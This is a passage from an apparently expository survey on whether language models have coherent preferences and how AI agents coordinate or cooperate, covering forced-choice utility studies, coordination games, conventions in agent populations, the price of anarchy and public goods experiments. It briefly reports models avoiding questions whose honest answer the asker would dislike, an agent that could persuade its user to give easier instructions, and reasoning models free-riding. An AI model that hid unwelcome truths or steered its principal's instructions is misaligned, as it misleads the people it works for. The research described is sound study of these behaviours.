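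In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models make forced choices between outcomes. The outcomes were policies, or lives saved among people of a particular country or religion or among a species of animal. A utility function fitted to each model's choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome as a reward if the entry won.

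For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once when promised an outcome from the top third of its preference ranking and once when promised an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models then judged which piece of writing was better without seeing the promised outcomes. Across 8,400 comparisons, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time excluding ties, a rate statistically indistinguishable from chance.

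The models could have written better, since adding a plea for effort to the prompt produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. Preferred outcomes did no better than offering no outcome at all, which suggests the models weren't just treating the saving of any lives as a good reason to write well. Harmful causes did affect the writing, as pieces written for them won only 40.5% of comparisons with pieces written for no cause. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so this effect may come from safety training rather than the fitted rankings.

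The experiment directly compares two of the four candidates, the goal stated in a prompt and the dispositions left by training. The plea for effort, which states a goal, had a large effect. Promising the agent outcomes that ranked high in the forced choices, which measure those dispositions, had almost no effect.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, also studied dispositions, but the models had to carry out what they chose. In one experiment, 20 models chose between a task and a version twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks required equally long outputs, models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. This difference was larger in more capable models.

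In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers had let models write about anything they liked and then written questions that called for similar answers. Nearly every model preferred these to real questions that people had posted on Quora. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not want to hear. The researchers estimated that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about one time in seven.

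Wang and colleagues confirmed that more capable models' choices between questions contained fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. They found a similar trend in choices between professional tasks, but it almost disappeared when they excluded models that strongly favoured whichever option was listed first or whichever was listed second. They argue that those models belong in the comparison because favouring a position is itself incoherent. Mazeika and colleagues instead average over both orders, which would treat this habit as indifference between the options. Part of the disagreement about how coherent models are therefore comes from how researchers treat this habit.

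### Why these results are compatible

When a utility function fits a model's answers to one kind of question well, those answers rank options in a stable order. Another kind of question might produce a different order, and the order might not affect how well the model performs tasks. For example, a person could consistently say that a charity should fund hospitals before theatres, yet write equally good essays for both. The axioms of utility theory allow this because they apply only to choices between options, and writing the essays involves no such choice.

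The studies also differ in how much inconsistency they can detect. Predicting 92% of choices leaves 8% wrong, which is a small share when describing 500 outcomes. Errors matter more in Ajayi and colleagues' test, where one wrong step out of six is enough to fail. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that an agent may respond separately to the wording of each comparison, so choices that are firm individually don't form a single ranking.

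Wang and colleagues' results are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's because choosing a task and working hard for a reward are different kinds of behaviour. A study by Slama and colleagues (2026), which Zhou and Ackerman cite, found the same division. Models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and when they refused requests, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

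The finding about American and Japanese lives therefore doesn't imply that GPT-4o would work harder to save people in Japan. But a model dividing medical aid between countries would face choices much like those in the original test, and it might choose unfairly even though preferences failed to work as incentives.

### Norms and roles in place of preferences

A more radical criticism is that agents, human or artificial, do not generally decide by ranking possible outcomes. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) builds on work by the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen. On this account, people act as though they judged what sort of situation they were in and what sort of person they were, then did what such a person would normally do in that situation.

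Leibo and colleagues simulate this with a language model, adding relevant memories to its prompt. The model generates the two judgements, then takes the action it predicts such a person would take. It never needs to compare the values of different outcomes.

The answers depend on norms, which according to this theory exist because a community regularly approves of some behaviour and disapproves of others. Even arbitrary norms can matter a great deal to people. Religious dissenters have accepted persecution over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three, a choice with no material consequences. A defender of utility theory can reply that a utility function can include other people's disapproval as a consequence. But a function that only assigned values to the two gestures would need changing whenever the norm changed.

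Leibo and colleagues think that language models fit their account better than older designs did. A cleaning robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but put aside a stray phone, which probably belongs to someone. In 2016 this looked hard because researchers assumed that a designer would have to write such common sense into the robot's reward. A language model already has this common sense, and a user can just tell it to behave as a human janitor would. It is more likely to fail by losing track of its role than by pursuing a badly written reward.

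The argument relies on the claim that the most powerful systems learned by imitating people rather than by maximising rewards. That claim is less true than it was in 2024, because developers now also train models extensively with rewards for correct answers, especially in programming.

One result in *Utility Engineering* supports the idea that a model's preferences depend on the role it plays. To compare models with politicians, Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians and fitted a separate utility function to each. The resulting policy preferences ranged from left-wing to right-wing. The ranking that stayed stable across languages and misspellings therefore belongs to the model in its usual role, and telling the model to play someone else can replace that ranking.

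*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues against fixed preferences partly on practical grounds. For many utility functions, no feasible amount of computation can find choices that obey the axioms, so a real agent has to approximate. Almost any behaviour fits some utility function, so the paper recommends instead studying how developers train a system, how much computation it can use, and which kinds of system are likely to succeed in the market.

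An obvious compromise is to let the utility function depend on the context. If s is the state of the world and c is the user's current instruction, designers could give the agent a reward R(s, c) that changes with the instruction. But an agent that maximises its total reward over time,

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T),

also has a reason to influence which instructions it receives. It might persuade its user to ask for something easier. The paper's remedy is to leave the agent's preferences incomplete, so that it ranks outcomes within a task but does not prefer one task to another.

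### Utility as an approximation

This criticism still allows utility functions within a single task. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that people are usually willing to make trade-offs in a particular context, even if they have no general exchange rate between their values. A traveller who cannot compare liberty with security can still decide how much extra to pay for a later flight, and an agent that only books that flight needs to know just that trade-off.

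Explaining behaviour by its appropriateness can also explain too much, because after the fact one can nearly always describe a role and situation in which an agent's behaviour was appropriate. Leibo and colleagues say that a theory should be judged by its usefulness. By that standard, the forced-choice results favour utility functions for some purposes, since about 9,000 comparisons were enough to predict most of GPT-4o's choices among nearly 125,000 possible pairs.

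Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest starting with the goal in the prompt when an agent acts for a principal. The dispositions that Wang and colleagues found could still lead the agent away from that goal. For example, an agent that avoids unwelcome truths might be slow to tell its principal that a negotiation is going badly. Researchers would have to test the agent in the kind of situation it will face to learn whether this happens, since a ranking from one format may not carry over to another.

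How accurate the utilities need to be depends on the game. In the TCP game, installing the defective version saves a user one millisecond whatever the colleague does, so errors of less than half a millisecond in each payoff cannot change the user's best action. Alice expected a utility of 51.75 from the club and 50 from staying home, so underestimating the first by 2% and overestimating the second by 2% would have kept her at home. Errors of a few per cent, like those Ford and colleagues found for flights and apartments, would not change the prediction for the TCP users but could reverse the one for Alice.

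## Coordination failures when interests overlap

Even someone who knows every agent's utility function may be unable to predict what the agents will do. In Battle of the Sexes, a couple with different favourite films must each choose which one to go to, without being able to contact each other. If they meet, the one whose favourite it is gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they don't, both get 0. Meeting at either film is an equilibrium, and the payoffs give no basis for predicting one over the other. The couple will miss each other if each goes to their own favourite, and also if each goes to the other's.

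The game has a third equilibrium, in which both choose at random. The wife will only randomise if both films give her the same expected payoff. If her husband goes to her favourite with probability q, she expects 2q from going there and 1 − q from going to his. These are equal when q = 1/3, so he chooses his own favourite with probability 2/3. By symmetry, she chooses hers with probability 2/3.

They then meet at her film with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 and at his with probability 2/9. The other 5/9 of the time they go to different films, so each has an expected payoff of 2 × 2/9 + 1 × 2/9 = 2/3. That is worse for both of them than always going to the same film, since even the one who dislikes it gets 1.

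### Sharing a coin flip

The couple can do better by agreeing to watch the same coin toss and go to her film on heads and his on tails. They always meet, and each expects a payoff of ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. Nobody has to enforce the result, because if the coin lands tails, the wife expects her husband at his film, so she gets 1 by going there and 0 by going to hers.

Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium in 1974. In it, a random device gives each player a recommendation, and following it is each player's best response if the others follow theirs. The recommendations can differ, as when a traffic light shows green to one driver and red to another.

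Players who meet repeatedly can coordinate by taking turns between their preferred options. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz et al., 2025) tested whether language models would do so. GPT-4 played ten rounds of Battle of the Sexes against a simple program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 earned 10 points when both players chose its favourite, 7 when both chose its partner's, and none when their choices differed. It chose its own favourite every time, so the players matched in only half the rounds and GPT-4 averaged 5 points per round. Following the alternation would have given each player an average of 8.5.

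When asked to predict its partner's next choice, GPT-4 did so correctly from round 5 onwards. When it had to make this prediction before choosing, it began to alternate from the same round. In a further test with 195 people, those who played against the version that predicted first matched its choices more often and scored higher than those who played against the version that did not.

Akata and colleagues also ran 1,224 ten-round games between five models, all now old. GPT-4 earned 99% of its maximum possible score in games where one outcome was best for both players, but 80% in the family of games that includes Battle of the Sexes. This comparison exaggerates the coordination problem, because the maximum is what a player would score if it got its favourite outcome in every round. A model that took turns perfectly in the game above would score only 85%.

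### Caution in the Stag Hunt

Agents can also fail to reach an outcome they all like best. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose whether to hunt a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which either can catch alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. If the other hunter goes for the stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 4p on average and hunting hare yields 3. Hunting stag is therefore worthwhile only if p is at least 3/4. Knowing that the other hunter is rational doesn't help you predict their choice, because a rational hunter who expected you to hunt hare would hunt hare too.

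John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten (1988) distinguished two ways of selecting an equilibrium in such games. The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player more, and here it is for both to hunt stag. The risk-dominant equilibrium is safer when you are unsure what the other player will do. In a symmetric game like this one, each player's risk-dominant choice is the best response to a partner who is equally likely to hunt stag or hare. Against such a partner, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 2 and hunting hare has a payoff of 3, so hunting hare is risk-dominant. If a shared stag were worth 10, hunting stag would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

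A little uncertainty about the payoffs can push rational hunters towards hare. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed this in 1993 with what they called global games. Suppose each hunter privately sees a slightly inaccurate estimate of what a shared stag is worth. A hunter whose estimate is below 3, the payoff from hare, hunts hare whatever the other does. A hunter whose estimate is just above 3 thinks there is about an even chance that the other hunter's estimate is below 3. Hunting stag would then pay only about 1.5 on average, so this hunter chooses hare too.

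The same reasoning applies to successively higher estimates until they reach 6, where an even chance that the other hunter joins is worth 3. So if the stag is really worth 4, both hunters choose hare, although each is almost certain that they would do better hunting the stag together.

This result concerns ideal reasoners. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), a study of language models that coordinate using corrupted public information, warns that such theories do not establish how the models form their beliefs.

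### Talking first

Cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs, can help in both games. If only the wife can send a message, she can say that she is going to her favourite film. Her husband's best response is to join her, and she then has no reason to change her mind. But this favours the speaker, and if both send messages at once, they may announce different films.

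In the Stag Hunt above, a hunter who plans to catch a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and so gains nothing by falsely promising to hunt stag. Suppose instead that a lone hare hunter gets 3.5, because nobody else is chasing the hares. It is still an equilibrium for both to hunt stag, but a hunter who plans to catch a hare now wants the other to go after the stag. Honest and dishonest hunters would both promise to hunt stag, so the listener learns nothing from the promise. Aumann raised this objection in 1990, showing that talk may fail to secure an agreement even when that agreement would be stable.

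### Focal points

Agents that cannot talk may still converge on an option that stands out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who win a prize if they independently name the same number from 1 to 100. Random choices would match 1% of the time, but people often pick 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points. They stand out for reasons that do not appear in the payoffs, so knowing the agents' utility functions is not enough to identify them.

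A focal point works only if the same option stands out to everyone. Aharon and colleagues gave language models 28 multiple-choice questions that researchers had previously put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. The models agreed with each other more than people did when told simply to pick an answer. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

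In the Nottingham questions, the models tended to choose options that were central in some way, while people used a wider range of cues, including cultural ones. Asking the models for the most culturally relevant option raised their performance to human level or above. More reasoning did not help, and GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list.

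Focal points can also help when interests conflict. In another of the study's games, two players sit at different positions on a board and must decide who gets each of several disks. If they disagree about a disk, both lose 20% of its value. An obvious solution is to give each disk to the nearest player, and GPT-oss-120B played much like a program that follows this rule. The study paired the models with choices that students had made in earlier research. The students' choices earned an average of 32.0 points against GPT-oss-120B and 18.8 against the smaller GPT-oss-20B, while both models averaged about 28.5. The larger model therefore coordinated better with people without lowering its own score.

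### How conventions form

Some focal points come from past behaviour. For example, drivers in a country where everyone has always kept left expect each other to keep left. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied whether language models could establish a convention like this without central direction.

One experiment used populations of 24 copies of a language model. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each named a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points each if the letters matched and losing 50 each if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five encounters, and their prompts did not mention a wider population. With three of the four models tested, all the agents were using the same letter by round 15. Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

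Some letters became the convention more often than others, even though all were equally good and even when individual agents showed no preference. With only Q and M available, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third encounter, they chose M 56.3% of the time.

The difference came from how agents reacted to failure. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, played M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it played Q next only 45% of the time. Developers who tested each agent alone, before it had any history, would not have found this bias.

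Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the rival letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% with Llama 2. Conventions that a population was less likely to adopt were also easier to overturn. An attacker who controls a few agents could therefore change some conventions, even though no ordinary agent would gain by abandoning them on its own.

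### Coordinating with a copy

Copies of the same model may not need a history of play to coordinate, because each can predict the other by considering what it would do itself. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu et al., 2026) tested this with 13 models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each model played single rounds without communication, knowing only that its counterpart was the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst possible total payoff to 1 for the best, with 0 for the total payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium.

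Gemini scored a perfect 1 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four, but 0.47–0.60 in the other three, which included Battle of the Sexes. Two of the smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, scored 0.7–0.9 in the Stag Hunt. But Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in Battle of the Sexes, and several small models scored below −0.5 in games where players gain by choosing different actions.

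Sinishaw and colleagues argue that identical reasoning helps when both players need to choose the same action, but leaves them no way to take different roles. For example, two copies that both insist on their favourite film will go to different films, as will two that both give way. Larger groups were harder too. When teams of two or three agents played each other with three actions per agent, nearly all the models scored below 0 in nearly every kind of game. The researchers did not test Gemini or GPT-5.6 Luna on teams because of the cost.

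Agents from different developers cannot rely on being copies of each other to coordinate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, 16 of which played against each other as well as against fixed programs. Coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%, while cooperation rates in social dilemmas ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. A model can therefore coordinate fairly well even if it rarely cooperates. But the coordination rate is an average over six games, including Matching Pennies, where one player wants to avoid a match. Models may differ more in individual games like Battle of the Sexes.

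### Asking what "we" should do

Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden argued that people sometimes coordinate through team reasoning, asking "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what the other will do?" When two hunters each look for a best response, each one's answer depends on the other's. Team reasoners each hunt stag, because both hunting stag is best for the pair.

The clearest case is a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each get 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing Low is also an equilibrium, even though High seems the obvious choice, because neither player gains by switching alone. Team reasoning, in which each player asks which combination of choices is best for the pair, rules out Low.

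More generous utility functions would not have the same effect. Suppose each stag hunter wants to maximise the pair's total payoff, and their payoffs are measured on the same scale. The total is 8 if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare and 3 if they choose differently. Hunting stag is now worthwhile if the other hunter does so with probability 3/8 or more, compared with 3/4 when each maximises only their own payoff. But both hunting hare is still an equilibrium, since switching alone would cut the total from 6 to 3.

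Individualists reply that ordinary beliefs about other players can explain coordination without players reasoning as a "we". Cognitive hierarchy theory, for example, assumes that players expect others to think less deeply than they do. If your partner in Hi-Lo chooses at random, your average payoff is 1 from High and 0.5 from Low, so you choose High. Someone who expects you to reason this way also chooses High. But in the Stag Hunt, the same reasoning leads players to hunt hare, because hare is the better response to a random partner.

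Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (2010) used experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham to compare two explanations of how people coordinate, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory, so people may reason differently in different settings.

Individualists can also object that a team reasoner needs a partner who reasons the same way. If everyone who isn't a team reasoner hunts hare, hunting stag is worthwhile only when the chance of meeting another team reasoner is at least 3/4, the same threshold as before. Team reasoning also doesn't settle which film to see in Battle of the Sexes, because both give the couple the same total. It is most convincing in games like Hi-Lo, where one outcome is clearly best for the group and ordinary beliefs would usually lead players there anyway.

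### When standards of fairness differ

Team reasoning also requires agents to agree on what is best for the team. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows how agents can fail to agree on this even though they all want to cooperate. In the paper's version of Battle of the Sexes, the first option gives the players 4 and 1, the second gives them 2 each, and they get nothing if they choose differently. The table compares three standards for choosing among the two options and a fair coin flip between them.

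| Standard | First option (4, 1) | Second option (2, 2) | Coin flip (3, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| Highest payoff for the worse-off player | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Highest product of payoffs | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |

All three standards are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names would not change the result, but each leads to a different choice. In the symmetric game, however, the coin flip satisfies all three.

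Impartiality still rules out some demands. For example, no impartial standard would rank payoffs of 1 and 11 above payoffs of 15 and 10. Ranking outcomes by the product of the players' payoffs also has the advantage of not requiring comparable utility scales, since doubling one player's payoffs doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged. But a principal who cares about equality need not accept this as a reason to use the product.

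Coordination could fail if two companies trained negotiating agents separately and then let them meet. Stastny and colleagues simulated this by pairing agents that had learned separately. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, which have one obvious cooperative outcome, they usually cooperated. In games with several reasonable outcomes, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they followed the same standard for choosing among the outcomes, and much worse if they followed different standards. In one game, some agents also punished partners for following a different standard, as if those partners had cheated.

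Each agent then received a set of acceptable standards. If an agent noticed its partner following a different standard, it picked again at random from its own set. It punished only behaviour it recognised as real cheating. In the repeated version of the game in the table, coordination then failed only when the two agents' sets had no standard in common.

A flexible agent, which accepts either the highest total or a more equal split, will end up with the equal split whenever its partner accepts nothing else. In the game above, the second player's principal can therefore gain by training an agent to accept only the equal split, because that agent gets 2 instead of 1 when its partner is flexible. But if the first player's principal trains an agent to accept only the highest total, both agents get nothing.

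## Social dilemmas, where individual gain leaves everyone worse off

A couple who end up at different films have failed to coordinate. The two TCP users have a different problem. Even if they agreed to install the correct software, each would gain by secretly installing the defective version. Such dilemmas often involve many agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online service used by many AI assistants, each acting for a different person. An assistant that sends requests as fast as it can may help its user, but if too many do so, the service slows down for everyone.

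### Public goods

In the simplest version of the public goods game, each of n players has one unit of money and chooses whether to keep it or contribute it. An organiser multiplies the contributions by k and divides the result equally among all n players, including those who gave nothing. If n_c players contribute, the payoffs are

- contributor: n_c k/n
- free-rider: n_c k/n + 1.

Suppose m of the other players contribute. A player gets (m + 1)k/n by contributing and mk/n + 1 by keeping the money. Keeping it is better by 1 − k/n whatever m is, so free-riding is strictly dominant if k is below n. But if k is above 1, everyone does better when all contribute than when none do, because each player gets k instead of 1.

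With two players and k = 1.5, this game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. With four players and k = 2, a contributor gives up 1 and gets back ½, while the other three players gain 1½ in total. With 64 players and the same k, a contributor gets back only 1/32.

### Thresholds and shared stocks

In a collective-risk game, the group averts a disaster only if enough players contribute. In Willis and colleagues' version, every player receives k if at least m players contribute, and each free-rider keeps 1 whether or not the group succeeds. Suppose there are four players, with m = 2 and k = 2. If exactly one other player contributes, a player gets 2 by contributing and 1 by free-riding. Otherwise, contributing doesn't affect whether the group averts the disaster, and it lowers the player's payoff by 1.

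Free-riding is therefore no longer dominant. If the players don't randomise, either nobody contributes at equilibrium or exactly two do. When two contribute, they get 2 each and the free-riders get 3, so the players also have to settle who will contribute.

A common-pool game involves a stock that regrows, such as fish. With n players and a stock of S, a restrained player takes S/(2n) and a greedy one takes S/n. When everyone is restrained, half of a full stock remains, and it regrows to full size by the next round. When everyone is greedy, nothing remains and the stock never recovers.

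A greedy player reduces its own later harvests, but this matters less in a large group. Over 20 rounds with three restrained partners, a player that is always greedy earns about 15% more than it would by showing restraint, and each partner loses about 42%. With 63 restrained partners, the greedy player earns nearly twice as much, and each partner loses only about 1.5%.

### The price of anarchy

In 1999 Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed measuring how much self-interested choices harm a group by dividing the total cost in the worst equilibrium by the lowest achievable total cost. Papadimitriou later named this ratio the price of anarchy, according to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019), which traces the idea to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920.

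In Pigou's example, drivers can take either of two roads between the same towns. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. It never takes longer than the wide road, so at equilibrium everyone uses it and everyone's journey takes an hour. If a planner could choose x, the average journey would take

x × x + (1 − x) × 1 = 1 − x + x² hours.

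This is lowest at x = ½, where it equals ¾, so the price of anarchy is 1 ÷ ¾ = 4/3. Under the planner's arrangement, half the drivers would save 30 minutes and the others would lose nothing. But the arrangement isn't an equilibrium, because anyone on the wide road could save 30 minutes by switching.

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos showed in 2002 that the ratio is at most 4/3 in any road network with linear delays, a result that *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) reviews. A delay is linear if it equals ax + b, where x is the traffic on the road and a and b are nonnegative constants that can differ between roads.

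The bound has a short proof. Let f be the traffic on a road at equilibrium and g its traffic in the best arrangement. At equilibrium every driver is already on a fastest route, so if the delays stayed fixed, moving drivers to the best arrangement could not reduce the total. Adding up over all roads,

Σ(af + b)f ≤ Σ(af + b)g.

On each road, (af + b)g equals (ag + b)g + a(f − g)g. Since (f − g)g is at most f²/4, a(f − g)g is at most a quarter of the drivers' total travel time on that road at equilibrium. If E is the total travel time across all roads at equilibrium and O is the lowest possible total, then summing over the roads gives E ≤ O + E/4, so E ≤ 4O/3.

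This proof assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. When each driver is a noticeable part of it, the worst ratio is 5/2, as *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020) notes. Delays that rise more steeply with traffic also raise the ratio. If Pigou's narrow road took x⁴ hours, the price of anarchy would be about 2.15.

Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that adding a road can make every driver's journey longer. Suppose drivers can get from a start to a finish through either town A or town B. The roads from the start to A and from B to the finish each take x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use them. The other two roads always take an hour. Drivers split evenly, so each journey takes 1½ hours.

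Now suppose someone builds a road from A to B that takes no time to drive. Every driver goes from the start to A and then through B to the finish, because this route uses both of the roads that never take more than an hour. Both roads fill up and the journey takes 2 hours. No driver can do better by returning to an old route, which also takes 2 hours. The best possible average is still 1½ hours, so the price of anarchy is again 4/3.

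Slowing some roads can reduce the harm from selfish routing. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) shows that, for two parallel roads with linear delays, adding well-chosen delays lowers the worst-case ratio of selfish to optimal total travel time from 4/3 to about 1.19, even after counting the added delays in the selfish total.

The price of anarchy in real networks is often well below the worst case. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) found that it was exactly 1 in a standard model of the Sioux Falls roads, up to about 37,000 trips an hour. It rose above 1 in heavier traffic, then fell back towards 1 as traffic became very heavy.

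The ratio also depends on what is counted. If Pigou's drivers all spent another hour reaching the two roads, counting that hour would lower the ratio from 1.33 to 1.14, although self-interested choices would still waste an average of 15 minutes per driver.

### When agents must learn how to cooperate

In the games described so far, an agent cooperates by picking an option. Agents that share a fishery or a warehouse floor have to cooperate through many small actions, and may need to learn how. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studied this with two simple video games. Each agent learned by trial and error, using a neural network to estimate its own future rewards and treating the other agent as part of the environment.

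In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth one point each. Each agent can also fire a beam that temporarily removes the other after two hits. Firing earns no points, but it can leave an agent alone with the apples. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often when apples were scarce and less when they were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and a capture earns a larger reward if both wolves are nearby.

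The researchers tested whether these games were social dilemmas by matching cooperative and uncooperative agents against each other and putting their average rewards in a two-by-two table. Gathering's dilemmas were mostly Prisoner's Dilemmas. Wolfpack also produced Stag Hunts and games of Chicken. In Chicken, each player's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does, such as defecting against a cooperator.

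Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but less likely to hunt alone in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of each skill. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. Extra capacity therefore encouraged conflict in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack, a difference that a payoff table would not show.

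Researchers still use such environments. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) released a faster set in *SocialJax* and checked that each environment is a social dilemma.

### Hundreds of strategies written by language models

Willis and colleagues had language models write complete strategies in advance, which made it practical to simulate large groups. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described strategies in words for the public goods, collective-risk and common-pool games, then translated them into code. Half the prompts asked for a selfish strategy, using words such as "opportunistic", and half for a collective one, using words such as "altruistic". Each model wrote 512 strategies per game and attitude, for a total of 9,216.

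The games lasted 20 rounds, and players could see only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. The researchers first mixed each model's selfish and collective strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They scored welfare from 0% for the lowest possible total payoff to 100% for the highest.

GPT's selfish strategies scored close to 0% in the public goods game when they were in the majority. Gemini's did much better even in entirely selfish groups, apparently because they often contributed in the first round. Asking for a collective strategy did not guarantee a good result, since groups of 64 collective Gemini strategies reached only 50% in the common-pool game.

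The researchers then simulated 512 users who could each change their model and attitude. In each generation, users played at least four games and compared their earnings with those of a randomly chosen peer. A user copied the peer with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is how much more the peer earned, scaled so that the largest possible difference is 1. The chance of copying was therefore 50% if the two earned the same and 73% if the peer earned more by the largest possible amount. Users also occasionally switched at random. The table shows averages after 2,000 generations.

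| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Imitation therefore led to mostly selfish populations and low welfare in the larger groups. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some consist, by chance, entirely of collective users, who earn enough for others to copy them. A group of 64 is much less likely to consist entirely of collective users.

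Larger groups also gave each player less reason to contribute. Because k stayed at 2 in the public goods game, a contributor got back half of each contribution in a group of four but only 1/32 in a group of 64. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of group size from the effect of weaker incentives. In practice, the incentive to contribute often does weaken as a group grows, as with assistants that share an online service.

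### Reasoning and free-riding

Some early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were much less cooperative than models that answered immediately. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) put models in a group of four and gave each one 100 points to keep or contribute. The game doubled all contributions and split them equally among the group. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model contributed.

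| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96 | o1: 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100 | Flash Thinking: 2 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 23 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99 | With extended thinking: 93 |

OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o and o1 differently in other ways, so Li and Shirado also asked GPT-4o to reason in 15 steps, and it then contributed 33% of the time. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

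In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had agents play in groups of seven for 15 rounds. Agents could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed at most a quarter of its tokens in 69% of cases, while four models without built-in reasoning never contributed so little. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, also never contributed so little at medium effort, and usually gave about half of its tokens.

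A larger study found no general link between reasoning and selfishness. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open-weight models in six games and measured how far their play was from the best outcome for the group. On a scale where 0 is that outcome and 1 is the selfish equilibrium, reasoning versions were 0.02 further from the group's best outcome (95% interval −0.07 to 0.11). Prompting models to reason step by step also had no effect.

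Only 2.4% of play in the public goods game and 0.5% in the common-pool game came close to the best outcome for the group. Reasoning may help an agent find selfish strategies in some games and cooperative ones in others, as larger networks did in Gathering and Wolfpack.

### Contributing whatever the risk

A model can also cooperate when there is nothing to gain. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had groups of six play a ten-round collective-risk game. Each player started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 per round. If the group contributed less than 120 in total, everyone lost their remaining units with probability p.

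If everyone gives an equal share of the target, which is 20, each player keeps 20. A player who gives nothing makes the group miss the target and expects to keep 40(1 − p). Giving 20 is therefore a best response only if 20 ≥ 40(1 − p), or p ≥ ½. Below that risk, players concerned only with their expected payoffs should contribute nothing. Nobody contributing is also an equilibrium at higher risks, as long as the disaster isn't certain.

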